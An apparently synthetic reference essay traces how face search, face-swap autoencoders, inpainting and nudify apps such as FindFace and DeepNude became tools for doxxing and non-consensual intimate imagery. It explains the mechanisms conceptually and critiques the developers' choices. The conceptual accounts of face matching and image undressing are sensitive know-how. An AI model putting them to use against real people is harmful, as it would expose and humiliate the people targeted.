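# How capabilities built for ordinary uses become harassment tools

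## What repurposing means and how it happens

Repurposing means using a capability built for another purpose to harm someone, with little or no change to the technology. In February 2016 Russian developers released FindFace, an app that matched a stranger's photograph to their page on the social network VKontakte, and offered it as a way to make new friends. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) reported that by April users of an anonymous message board were using the app to identify women pictured in pornography and on a prostitution site, then messaging the women's families and friends. In late December 2025 Grok, a chatbot that people can summon in public conversations on the social network X, gained a button for editing images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that users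 used the button to remove some or all of the clothes from women and children in photographs, and that on 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 attempts within ten minutes to put people into bikinis.

FindFace matched faces and Grok edited pictures, as they were built to do, and nobody had to break into anything in either case. The harm came from whose face or picture was used. Such technology is dual-use, meaning that the same function serves both harmless and harmful ends. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main techniques for making and altering pictures of people and finds that none is malicious in itself, though each can be misused.

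### Harassment, doxxing and image-based abuse

*SoK*, by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, defines online harassment as an aggressor, alone or in a group, singling out a person or group to inflict emotional harm. That includes coercive control and making someone afraid of sexual or physical violence. This targeting separates harassment from propaganda and false news, which aim at as many people as possible. Money is rarely the motive. A security team can stop a good deal of fraud by cutting off the profit, but Thomas and colleagues see no equivalent for an attacker driven by ideology or a wish for control. In their survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries, 48% reported some form of online hate or harassment.

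Doxxing takes its name from "dropping documents", a form of revenge among hackers in the 1990s. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, describes it as the deliberate public release of someone's personal information by a third party, often to humiliate, threaten, intimidate or punish them. He sorts cases by what the target loses: anonymity, when someone identifies an anonymous person; obscurity, when an address or telephone number makes the person easy to find; or credibility, when someone releases intimate details to discredit them.

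Doxxing can involve details that are already public. According to Douglas, it creates a verifiable link between one kind of knowledge about a person and another. In 2016, the women's faces were already on film and their VKontakte pages were already online, and FindFace linked the two. Douglas's definition also covers journalists unmasking wrongdoers, which he thinks is sometimes justified. From here on, "doxxing" means only revealing a person's identity, address or other private details in order to expose them to harm.

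Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (SNCII) means AI-made sexual or nude images of a real person who has not consented. This does not include fakes of fictional characters, and *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who make SNCII, excludes them. Mai and colleagues write that it is still unsettled how closely a generated face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. Sexual imagery of anyone under eighteen is classed separately as child sexual abuse material, whether or not there was consent, and some definitions do not require a real child.

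The press often calls SNCII "deepfake pornography". Many researchers avoid the phrase because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy, an argument that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) takes from activists. "Child pornography" fell out of favour on similar grounds, since children cannot consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) points out that "deepfake" is also too broad, because a deepfake need not be sexual and could be, for example, a forged speech by a politician.

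There is no agreed replacement term. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists half a dozen rival terms and acronyms, and notes that some scholars keep "pornography" to stress the prurient intent. The choice of term can change what a study counts. "Explicit" covers less than "intimate", and Ding and colleagues include distribution and blackmail under their label, while other writers mean only making the image. Figures published under similar acronyms may therefore not be comparable.

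### The technical parts

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score, such as how insulting a sentence is. To train a spam filter, for example, people mark thousands of emails as junk or not junk, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores agree with those marks. The mail program then moves anything that scores above a threshold, say 0.9 out of 1, to the junk folder. The model that produces the score and the rule that acts on it are separate pieces of software. A programmer can therefore make the filter collect junk, without changing the model, by rewriting the rule to keep the high-scoring emails and discard the rest.

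An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, that represents a face, text or image so that similar items lie close together. A model learns face embeddings by training on many photographs of many people, which moves the embeddings for the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. Phones use these embeddings to gather every picture of the same grandmother into one album. To recognise her in a new photograph, the software computes the embedding of her face, measures its distance from each stored embedding and returns the nearest. This is called similarity search, and its effect depends almost entirely on which embeddings are stored. The same method that sorts two thousand family snapshots into albums can name a passer-by when it searches the profile pictures of a whole social network.

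A generative model learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, images or sound that follow them. Many people use one to draft emails. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to clean up images that developers have spoiled with random noise. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. Inpainting generates new content for one chosen region of a photograph, whether that region shows a litter bin or a shirt, and leaves the rest unchanged. Mai and colleagues compare it to filling in the blanks in a sentence. According to *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026), Photoshop offers inpainting as "generative fill", and "undress" features use the same technique.

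Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A publisher might fine-tune an image model on its illustrator's drawings so that new pictures match the old ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that takes less computing power, leaves the original model unchanged and stores a limited set of adjustments in a separate add-on file. Mai and colleagues note that people can train these files on consumer hardware and share them without the model itself. A file trained to reproduce one woman's face is the same kind of file as one trained to reproduce a drawing style.

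An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A doctor's office might run one on its own computer to transcribe dictation, so that no recording leaves the building. That privacy also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, by contrast, can monitor requests and block outputs. According to Mai and colleagues, developers of open-weight models have only indirect evidence of use, such as download counts, and much of it is easy to falsify or disappears when people move to private channels.

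### Three routes

Inversion means taking a system built to detect or avoid something and making it seek or produce that thing. For example, a harasser can take a classifier that scores insults so a website can hide them, and use it to pick the most cruel of a thousand candidate messages.

Recombination joins two or more harmless tools into a harmful one. Someone with camera glasses, a face search site and a language model that summarises public records can find the name and home address of a stranger on a train.

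Direct misuse needs neither step, because the tool does what it was built to do, but to someone who has not agreed. One example is giving a face-swap app a classmate's face and a nude body. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes tests in which 109 of 155 such apps allowed the swap.

These three names are this reference's own labels for sorting cases, not established terms, and one case can follow more than one route. In the FindFace campaign, the search itself was direct misuse, but the harassers also needed copies of the women's pages and a messaging system that reached the women's relatives. Grok's owner had already done some of the joining by putting an image editor inside a social network.

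These categories are useful mainly because they suggest where a developer might have looked for problems beforehand. A developer can spot inversion by examining a single system and asking what its worst-scoring outputs would look like if somebody wanted them. For direct misuse, the developer can check who appears in the input and whether that person had a say. Recombination is harder to anticipate because the missing piece may belong to another company or may not exist yet when the first piece goes on sale.

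Nudify services are websites, bots or apps offered for making a clothed person appear nude. The operator, rather than the customer, does the repurposing, by taking a general technique such as inpainting and offering it for this purpose through a page with an upload button. The customer then uses the service for its advertised function.

### When a capability becomes a product

That wrapping changes a great deal even when the underlying model stays the same. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older way of making SNCII into four steps: the abuser had to get a capable tool, find pictures of the target, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. Each step took effort, and there was a gap between making the image and spreading it. An edit button inside a social network combines all four steps into one public request.

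The most obvious change is that users need less skill. Daffalla and colleagues write that early face-swapping programs required users to collect training pictures, prepare sets of faces and train a model themselves. Ding and colleagues add that the results were uneven even when experts used the programs. With an app, users need only upload a picture, and the work takes minutes per victim and the price of some website credits instead of expertise, equipment and many hours of attention. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which summarizes research on nudify services and shared models, calls the barrier to using them "remarkably low" and adds that their capabilities have grown.

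The number of photographs needed has also fallen, and this may matter most for who gets hurt. Training a face-swap model took a collection of pictures of the target. A LoRA can work with as few as 20, according to Medeiros and colleagues, and a nudify service needs only one. Unlike actors and politicians, most private people did not have large collections of pictures online, but nearly everyone now has one clear photograph somewhere, on a social media page or in a school yearbook. Daffalla and colleagues cite a count of publicly reported SNCII incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. The true number is presumably higher, because the count leaves out cases that never reached the press.

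Expertise has moved from the people who use the tools to the people who build and package them. Medeiros and colleagues compared 282,154 comments from a thread on the message board 4chan with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, technically able users traded 156 LoRA files aimed at 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, users mostly shared links to 54 commercial nudify apps, and the model that 4chan users mentioned most, 1,049 times, came up only 18 times. The comparison covers only people who talk about the subject in forums, so it would miss someone who finds an app through an advertisement, uses it once and tells nobody.

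### The UI-bound attacker

Security engineers usually plan for an intruder with technical skill and no right to use the system. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a "UI-bound adversary" ("UI" for user interface), someone who is logged in legitimately and does harm through the ordinary screens and menus. For example, a husband who pays for the family telephone plan can read his wife's call history on the bill. He can also track her with an app made for finding friends or supervising children. The study drew on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors. It was qualitative and did not measure how common each tactic is, but it does show why standard defences such as password checks failed these women when the abuser owned the account.

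Daffalla and colleagues applied the idea to image apps. Their UI-bound attacker has a photograph of the victim and a nude picture of somebody else, uses only the features on the screen, and doesn't try to bypass safety filters. The abusers Freed and colleagues studied were current or former intimate partners of their victims, and many owned or shared the victims' devices and accounts. A face-swap app doesn't require that relationship or access, so anyone with a photograph of the victim could be the attacker, including a classmate or a stranger.

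An attacker who can use only the functions in a product's menus is the easiest kind for its developers to imagine. Freed and colleagues therefore asked for safety reviews during design, in which developers would look for functions of interest mainly to abusers and hide or remove them.

### Two questions about each period

Each stage of the history from 2011 onwards raises the questions of what the makers expected and whether they could have foreseen the misuse from what was known then. The answers can differ, since a maker may have thought only of party photographs while newspapers were already reporting the harm. Another may have published a warning and released the product anyway.

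The criminologist Lisa Sugiura and the security researcher Jason Nurse observe that safety tools usually appear only after public pressure. One of their examples is Apple's AirTag, a tracker for personal belongings, which Apple updated to alert people when an unknown device was travelling with them. Such a delay might mean that nobody at the company thought of stalkers, or that somebody did but preventing stalking was not a priority.

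The best way to avoid hindsight when judging designers is to check what they could have known at the time. A designer who released a consumer app after 2018 could have read a detailed study of abusers who use only an app's menus. The makers of FindFace did not have that study in 2016, though advocates for survivors of partner violence had already been worrying about technology for years.

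## Searching for people by face, 2011 to 2017

A face search adds a step at each end of a similarity search. The software first detects the face in a photograph and ignores the rest of the picture. It then compares the face's embedding with those in its gallery, the stored collection of faces whose names or web pages it already has. Finally, it returns the nearest faces, leaving out any beyond a set threshold.

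To illustrate the comparison, suppose the software describes each face with only two numbers. The new photograph gives (0.2, 0.9), and the gallery contains Anna at (0.3, 0.8) and Boris at (0.9, 0.1). The software calculates the squared distance by subtracting the matching numbers, squaring the differences and adding them up. The result is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for Anna and 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 for Boris. If the threshold is 0.5, the search returns only Anna.

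*FaceNet* (2015) describes how Google trained a model of this kind on the same squared distances. No one specifies which features such a model uses. In *The end of privacy*, an investigation for the news site Meduza, Turovsky (2016) reports that the model behind FindFace described each face with about 80 numbers, and that its engineers did not know what many of them meant.

### Friends and strangers

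Facebook ran a face search when it suggested a friend's name for an uploaded photo. Frankle (2016), in *How Russia's New Facial Recognition App Could End Anonymity*, noted that Facebook compared the faces in an upload only with those of the user's friends, while FindFace compared them with every profile picture on VKontakte. He thought the algorithm was state of the art but not new, and that the innovation was the database. A company that offers photo tagging therefore already has most of a tool for identifying strangers, and the remaining difference is which faces it chooses to search.

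### A hundred wrong people

The size of the gallery also changes how often the search is wrong. The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people fall within the threshold. At an illustrative rate of one in a million, a search of 100 million people with one picture each returns on average about 100 wrong people (100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000), plus the target if she is in the gallery. The same software searching a user's 300 friends would produce a false match about once in 3,300 searches, which is why tagging can seem almost flawless.

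A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones, such as those involving an old photograph or a face turned to the side. Sorting by distance helps more, because the right person, if present, will often be near the top. But some face always ranks first, and a user who sees a close resemblance there may not ask whether the target was in the gallery.

Early test results gave little idea of this problem. The systems tested in *MegaFace* (2015) had come close to perfect scores on the leading benchmark of the time. When *MegaFace* added up to a million "distractors", faces of people outside the test set, to the gallery, most algorithms' performance fell by 70%, although FaceNet still identified 75% of the faces.

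Human checking of face matches is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014), at least five people graded each pair of photographs that the software had matched. Their agreement on whether a pair showed the same person was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. These graders had no stake in the answer, while someone hunting for a particular woman wants to find her and may be more willing to accept a wrong match.

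A face search can expose a person who merely looks like the target, and harassers could then send their messages to the wrong family. Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019) tested a later site that also searched VKontakte, by searching for an American college basketball player who had no page there. None of the results was him, but one was a Ukrainian boy who could have passed for him with a different haircut.

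### What researchers had shown by 2011

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman presented an early version of their work at the Black Hat security conference in 2011, almost five years before FindFace. They had used commercial face recognition software and public photographs. In the first experiment, they compared 5,818 pseudonymous dating site profiles from one American city with about 111,000 faces from the public Facebook pictures of people who seemed to live there. The computers made more than 500 million comparisons in about 15 hours. Based on the majority verdict of human graders, the researchers could link about one in ten dating profiles to a Facebook page, and usually to a real name.

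In the second experiment, the researchers photographed 93 volunteers on a college campus with a webcam and searched for them among pictures from the college's Facebook network. They identified 31% of the volunteers, with about three seconds of computing each. One volunteer had told them his privacy settings would make him impossible to find, but they found him in a picture on a friend's profile.

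The gallery in each experiment covered one city or one college, and Acquisti and colleagues warned that a larger gallery would produce more false matches. The one-in-ten figure also depends on graders' opinions, because the researchers could not confirm the identities of the dating site's members. Even so, the first experiment closely resembled what happened in Russia in 2016, because the researchers took faces from a site where people hid their names and searched for those faces on a site where people showed their names.

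### FindFace

The algorithm came from Artem Kukharenko, a Moscow programmer whose previous app guessed a dog's breed from a photograph. His company, NTechLab, had fewer than ten employees and four servers. In late 2015 it entered the University of Washington's MegaFace contest and beat Google in one test, finding 73.3% of the faces to Google's 70.5%. It lost to Google in another, 52% to 74.5%.

In January 2016, Maxim Perlin, who worked in advertising, approached Kukharenko and proposed a search app for VKontakte, which let outside developers extract its users' photographs. Kukharenko was not very interested but agreed to sell him a license to the algorithm. Perlin hired two developers and a manager, and they settled on a dating app because the most straightforward use was to photograph someone in the street and find their profile. The founders said the app searched 300 million pictures, according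 to Mic's *An Incredibly Accurate Facial Recognition App Is Coming*.

Before the launch, Perlin's team tried the search on extras in a feature film. Turovsky reports that they also tried it on screenshots from Russian pornographic films and photographs from prostitution websites. This second set of tests matters most for judging what the makers could have foreseen, because they had already run the search that the harassers would run two months later and had seen how well the app worked.

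FindFace opened on 18 February 2016. Perlin announced on Facebook that the app "brings anonymity to an end" and gave the example of photographing a pretty girl in a club, then learning her name and sending her a message. Wider interest came in late March, when the software developer Andrei Mima described using the app to find two women who had asked him to take their picture in St Petersburg six years earlier, so he could finally send it to them. Turovsky thought the post looked like a paid advertisement, though Mima also discussed the fear that the app would erode privacy.

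Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old photography student, wanted to illustrate fears about face search. He photographed about 100 passengers on the St Petersburg metro without asking them and searched for each one. Computerworld's *Your face is big data* (2016) reported that he found 60 to 70% of those aged roughly 18 to 35, and fewer of the older passengers. He then published his pictures beside their VKontakte photos. In Global Voices' *The Russian Art of Meta-Stalking* (2016), he said that a serial killer or a debt collector could use the face-search service in the same way. Ellery Roberts Biddle, a specialist in online harassment, objected in the same article that Tsvetkov had himself published strangers' faces without permission and made them easier to find.

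On 9 April, three days after news of the project appeared, someone posted a link to it on Dvach, an anonymous Russian imageboard, and users began a campaign to identify women who appeared in pornography or advertised sexual services. They saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages, so that deleting a page would not help, and posted pictures of the women with their children and parents. They also urged each other to write to the women's husbands and friends. The users said they were morally outraged by "corrupt and deceptive" women, but Global Voices noted that they also complained that such women ignored men like them. Turovsky writes of "supposed" porn actresses, and a woman who only resembled a performer would have had no easy way to prove it to the people who got the messages.

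VKontakte banned the group where participants were sharing the files after an anti-sexist community complained. Perlin said he could not prevent people from using FindFace this way, and offered to provide information that would help find the culprits. Kukharenko told Sanders (2016), in *'Your face Is big data'*, that people could stay out of the search just by making their accounts private. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky Lab replied in the same article that VKontakte did not let users hide their profile picture. Frankle concluded that the only way to stay out of the search was to delete the profile.

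FindFace could already leave people out of its search results, but it charged users 459 roubles a month, about $7, to hide their own profiles. When a television host asked Perlin what people could do if they did not want to be in the database, he suggested that they ask themselves why, and then that they pay for a premium account. Perlin could have made hiding a profile free, or included only people who had agreed. Acquisti and colleagues mention that a Swedish startup, Polar Rose, had designed a phone app that identified only people who had opted in and uploaded a photograph. A database of volunteers would have been far smaller and would have attracted less attention, but the women whom Dvach users were hunting would not have been in it unless they had joined.

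The misuse continued in June, when a stranger who had identified a woman with FindFace told her on VKontakte that he had a video of her in the toilet of a Moscow coffee shop. One of her relatives, a system administrator, then bought a premium account and spent about 30 hours searching for other women from hidden-camera videos to warn them. Most never answered, some were angry, and a few confirmed that they were in the footage. The app could not distinguish his searches from the stranger's. Perlin said that by the end of June people had downloaded it more than 1.3 million times and it was making a profit.

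### The companies that held back

Google had faced the same choice five years earlier. In May 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that a database of faces would cross "the creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to build one. He added that some other company would, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). Later that month he told a technology conference that Google had already built the technology and withheld it. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as saying that it could be used "in a very bad way as well as a very good way", though the organisation put little trust in his assurances. Schmidt later told students in Minnesota, the Star Tribune reported, that the system had a 50% chance of identifying a person in a room who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online.

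Facebook experimented for longer. Between 2015 and 2016 its employees built an app that named people when the user pointed a phone at them. The company told Business Insider that only employees could use it and that it recognised only employees and their friends who had turned face recognition on. *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release*, by the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill and reposted by MalwareTips, describes a separate demonstration in early 2017. The engineer Tommer Leyvand wore a baseball cap with a smartphone strapped to the brim. He turned towards a colleague, and after two seconds a robotic voice correctly said the man's name.

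The device could have helped people with poor sight or face blindness, or anyone who forgets a colleague's name at a party, as Facebook's engineers intended. But six years later the company, by then called Meta, had still not released it, according to a passage by Hill quoted in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023). The company may have had legal as well as ethical reasons. Its photo tagging had led to a class action in Illinois in 2015, which eventually cost it $650 million.

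### What restraint achieved

Schmidt's prediction was right. Restraint at Google and Facebook did not keep the technology scarce, because smaller companies had never agreed to the same limits. A company with four servers could match Google on at least one test, and Google had published its FaceNet method in 2015. Kukharenko kept the details of his own system secret, so it is unknown whether he used FaceNet. Hill told the EFF, a digital rights group, that Clearview AI, a later face search company, had made an ethical breakthrough more than a technological one, because it did what the large companies had been unwilling to do.

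The large companies did control which photographs a face search could cover. Perlin wanted to add social networks other than VKontakte to FindFace but could not, because Facebook and Instagram barred outside developers from extracting images. VKontakte had about 100 million active profiles in 2016, according to Mic, while Facebook had around a billion users. A face search run by Facebook over all its members' photographs would have exposed many more people than FindFace did. Holding back such a search for years spared some people, though nobody can count how many.

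The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argued for this kind of control two years before FindFace. He told Communications of the ACM in 2014 that if the owners of large photo collections outlawed face recognition apps, the apps would have to go underground, where they would struggle to raise money. His argument fits FindFace, which grew on a network that gave it access. It fits Facebook less well. Facebook declined to offer a search for strangers, but it made every member's main profile picture public, so anyone who could get past its limits on automated downloading could collect part of the gallery. Members could not opt out, and in the campus experiment nearly half the volunteers wrongly believed that their picture was not public. Frankle suggested that Facebook let members show strangers a different picture, or one too blurred for an algorithm to match.

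Public face search on VKontakte continued after FindFace went offline in September 2018, when its owners turned to government and business customers. The creator of the site that Bellingcat tested said he had gathered half a billion VKontakte photographs in the summer of 2018. Many of the site's results came from profiles whose owners had since deleted them or made them private, because VKontakte's servers still held the pictures.

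## Face swapping and the first undressing app, 2017 to 2020

Harassers could use FindFace to identify women in pornographic films. Less than two years later, free software let people put other women's faces into such films. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the software to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017 for swapping famous women's faces into pornographic videos.

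### How a face swap works

The central part of the software was an autoencoder, a model that learns to copy its own input. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture closely matches the original. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the encoder learns to keep the information most useful for rebuilding the picture.

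Face swapping needs a second decoder. Suppose a film studio wants to put an actor's face on his stunt double. Pictures of both men go through the same encoder, E, but decoder A rebuilds only the actor and decoder B rebuilds only the double. The studio trains E, A and B so that A(E(a)) ≈ a for every picture a of the actor and B(E(b)) ≈ b for every picture b of the double. Each decoder can store the fixed features of its one face, such as the shape of the nose, so the encoder mainly has to pass on what changes between pictures, such as the direction of the head and whether the mouth is open.

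To make the swap, the studio encodes a frame of the double as numbers and passes them to the actor's decoder. The result, A(E(b)), is the actor's face with the double's pose and expression. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same formula and points out that users must retrain the model for each new pair of people.

Nobody has to label the expressions or find pictures in which both people make the same face. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a popular program of this kind that needs only a video of each person. Its other parts are mostly older tools. Before training, the program finds and straightens the faces in each video, and afterwards it matches skin colours and blends the edges, using a photo-editing method from 2003. The separation between identity and expression is imperfect. Petrov and his colleagues found that the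 basic design carried over too little of the original scene's lighting, so they added a more complicated one.

The method needed a lot of pictures. One online seller that Ajder and colleagues found asked for 250 photographs of the target and took two days to make a video.

### Earlier uses

People first swapped faces by hand in programs such as Photoshop, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). Researchers later automated the work by warping one face to fit another or by building three-dimensional models of faces. In 2016, a system called Face2Face transferred a person's expressions to a face in a video in real time. Another research group treated identity as a style, so that a model could redraw one person's expression in the style of another person's face. Film-makers had used similar technology for years. Petrov and colleagues cite replacing a stunt performer's face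 with a star's as a commercially valuable use.

Sexual fakes are older than deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* traces them from darkroom composites to Photoshop. A researcher automating face swaps in 2016 could have predicted that someone would use the method for pornography, because people were already making sexual fakes by hand.

The Reddit user is a different case because he repurposed the technology himself, so he had nothing to foresee. He applied a general method to pornography, and everyone who later adapted his code started with software that had already been used that way. Cox, reporting for VICE's technology outlet Motherboard in 2019, called targeting and harassing women the "original, designed purpose" of deepfakes. That description fits the forum, but not autoencoders or the research on face swapping.

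### From actresses to classmates

Motherboard published the first detailed report, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017), on 11 December. It described a fake video of a Hollywood star. Within about a month, people were using an app based on the same technique to make videos of women they knew. VICE later reported that Reddit users had shared fakes of their high school girlfriends. IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* reported that one person in a chat room said they had collected hundreds of pictures from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages.

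Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018), summarising another Motherboard report, described users who gathered a woman's photographs from social media and then used face-search web apps to find pornographic performers who resembled her. The resemblance mattered because the software replaced only the face, not the rest of the performer's head. IBTimes UK noted that a seamless result was difficult if the two faces had different proportions.

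This is the clearest early case of recombination, although Engadget did not say how many people did it. People used one tool to download pictures for training, a similarity search to find a video, and the autoencoder to swap the face. The search worked much like FindFace but in the other direction, matching a woman's social media pictures against a gallery of pornographic performers. Members of lookalike pornography forums had made such matches by eye for years.

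The early lookalike searches came out before the face-swapping program existed, so their makers could hardly have planned for it. The adult film retailer HotMovies did not have that excuse when it launched its own lookalike search in December 2019, because the press had described almost two years earlier how people used such searches to choose videos for face swaps. Hall (2019) reported that the company advertised its search by finding pornographic "twins" for candidates in the Democratic presidential primary.

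### The bans and MrDeepFakes

Reddit closed the forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, on 7 February 2018 and rewrote its rules on involuntary pornography. The chat service Discord shut down servers devoted to the practice. Pornhub also announced a ban, but in April The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) reported BuzzFeed's finding that a search for "deepfake" on the site still brought up more than 70 videos. In September Google began accepting requests to block search results that falsely showed a person nude or in a sexual situation.

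Many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that opened in 2018. VICE's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’ to Vile*, published in 2022, described a video site for sharing and selling deepfake pornography, with a forum where makers taught one another. Members could also pay others to make custom videos. Its operators had a "blacklist" of celebrities who had recently turned 18, because the training pictures would inevitably include some taken when they were minors. The operators could evidently restrict whose faces members used, but the blacklist did not protect adults who had not consented.

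Meanwhile, making fakes had become a small trade. People who took requests told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the going rate was about $20 a video and that they were making fakes of co-workers, classmates and friends. Customers did not need to understand the software, but they still had to supply enough pictures.

### DeepNude

An app called DeepNude removed that requirement in June 2019. It used image-to-image translation, in which a model learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into an aerial photograph. DeepNude's makers trained a model to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude one. The model can't detect what is under the clothes, so it keeps the rest of the picture and invents a likely body based on its training pictures.

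The model was already trained, so the user needed only one photograph. Each image took 30 seconds to generate.

Ajder and colleagues explain that the app did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Image translation itself has no such restriction, so the makers' choice of training images determined who could be targeted.

The website opened on 23 June. The free version put a large watermark over each picture, and a $50 licence replaced it with a small mark reading "fake". The makers apparently foresaw that customers might pass the images off as real. But a label does little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing the picture, and anyone could try to crop out or cover the small mark.

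On 27 June Cole wrote about the app for Motherboard, and the attention brought so many visitors that the app's website went offline within a day. The makers said they had greatly underestimated demand and would release no more versions, because "the world is not ready for DeepNude". Their misgivings seem to have been limited, since in July they put DeepNude up for sale for $30,000, and an anonymous buyer bought it.

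Ajder and colleagues took their figure of 95,464 active users in June from the app's sale listing, and a seller has a reason to report a high number. But the app had spread too far for its makers to recall it. Other people repackaged copies and offered them through code repositories and file-sharing sites. Two new online services claimed to have improved versions and charged from $1 for a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use.

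### What the 96% figure counted

The most quoted statistic about deepfakes, that 96% of them are pornographic, comes from the same audit by Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that develops software for detecting fakes. In June and July 2019 they counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice the 7,964 the company had found in December 2018. Of the 14,678, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, a combined 14,056 videos, or 95.8%.

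The audit covered videos that the researchers could find on the English-language open web. They searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites and recorded the number of results. On YouTube, the same search mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels devoted to making them. They would have missed a deepfake on an ordinary YouTube channel, which pushes the measured pornographic share up. They also missed deepfakes in private chats, which probably pushes it down. The audit did not include DeepNude's output because it consisted of still images.

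The audit is therefore good evidence of what people published as deepfakes in the summer of 2019, but weaker evidence of everything they made. In the sample of pornographic videos that the researchers analysed, every subject was a woman and 99% worked in entertainment. Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had not found a single pornographic deepfake of a man. Private women are probably underrepresented, since a fake of a classmate is less likely to end up on a site for celebrity videos. The press at the time wrote mostly about the danger that deepfakes posed to elections.

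Later writers often quote the 96% figure without its date or original source. Deeptrace changed its name to Sensity after the audit, and Axbom credits the 2019 report to Sensity, which makes it look like a different study. He also writes that women were the victims in 99% of cases, but 99% was the share of victims who worked in entertainment. The article in VICE used the 2019 result to describe deepfakes in 2022. The figure is also easy to confuse with a separate estimate of 98% for 2023, by a group called Home Security Heroes, which *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025) repeats. The 96% figure describes the internet before undressing services and modern image generators became common.

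### Are the tools neutral?

Someone had meanwhile copied the code from the Reddit forum to GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software, and several open-source projects grew out of it. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of one such project, all men. They did not name the project, but they chose it because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so its members were probably more careful than most.

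Several of them said that a tool is neutral and its user is responsible. One compared the project to a paint company, which nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop for a fake.

They also argued that they could not take the software back. Their licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, and Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) notes that giving up control is the point of such licences. The members had considered filtering out pornographic content, but anyone can edit the code to remove the filter. One leader feared that a filter would drive users to an unfiltered copy whose community had no ethical rules. The members said that if the project closed, people would use a competitor.

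A few went further and argued that more deepfakes would help, because people would learn to distrust video. Petrov and colleagues make a similar case for DeepFaceLab and say it also supplies material for training detection software. Distrust might help with a forged political speech, but it does much less for a woman in a pornographic fake, who can be humiliated even when every viewer knows the video is false.

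DeepNude supports the claim about irreversibility, since its makers lost control of it within days. But that claim covers only code that is already public. The developers could still choose whether to publish the next version, how easy to make it to use, and whom to help. One member of the project admitted that a restriction would stop many people who want to make such pornography, because they are not interested in how the software works, and would leave only the good programmers. Whether he was right depends on how soon one of those programmers would have shared an unrestricted version that was just as easy to use.

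Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, asks in a talk about the study whether such arguments are true or "comforting fictions". She lists four, which appeal to the freedom to use code for anything, to openness, to the idea that the tool is just a hammer, and to inevitability. The best evidence against them comes from comparing what two projects did with similar technology.

The leaders of the project that Widder and colleagues studied published a statement against making fakes without consent. They prohibited any discussion of pornography and banned people who asked for help with it. Their motives were partly practical. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page and required a code of conduct before it would lift that restriction. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, but he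 ignored this because the reports helped him improve the software.

According to VICE, the GitHub page for the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab directed users to MrDeepFakes for its main guide, collections of face pictures and discussion of the software. People who wanted to learn about film effects were therefore sent to the largest site for deepfake pornography. Nikolay Chervoniy, one of the developers, told VICE that they were building a tool and that "how people use that tool is not our responsibility". VICE had seen chats in which he helped users who were clearly making pornography of people who had not consented.

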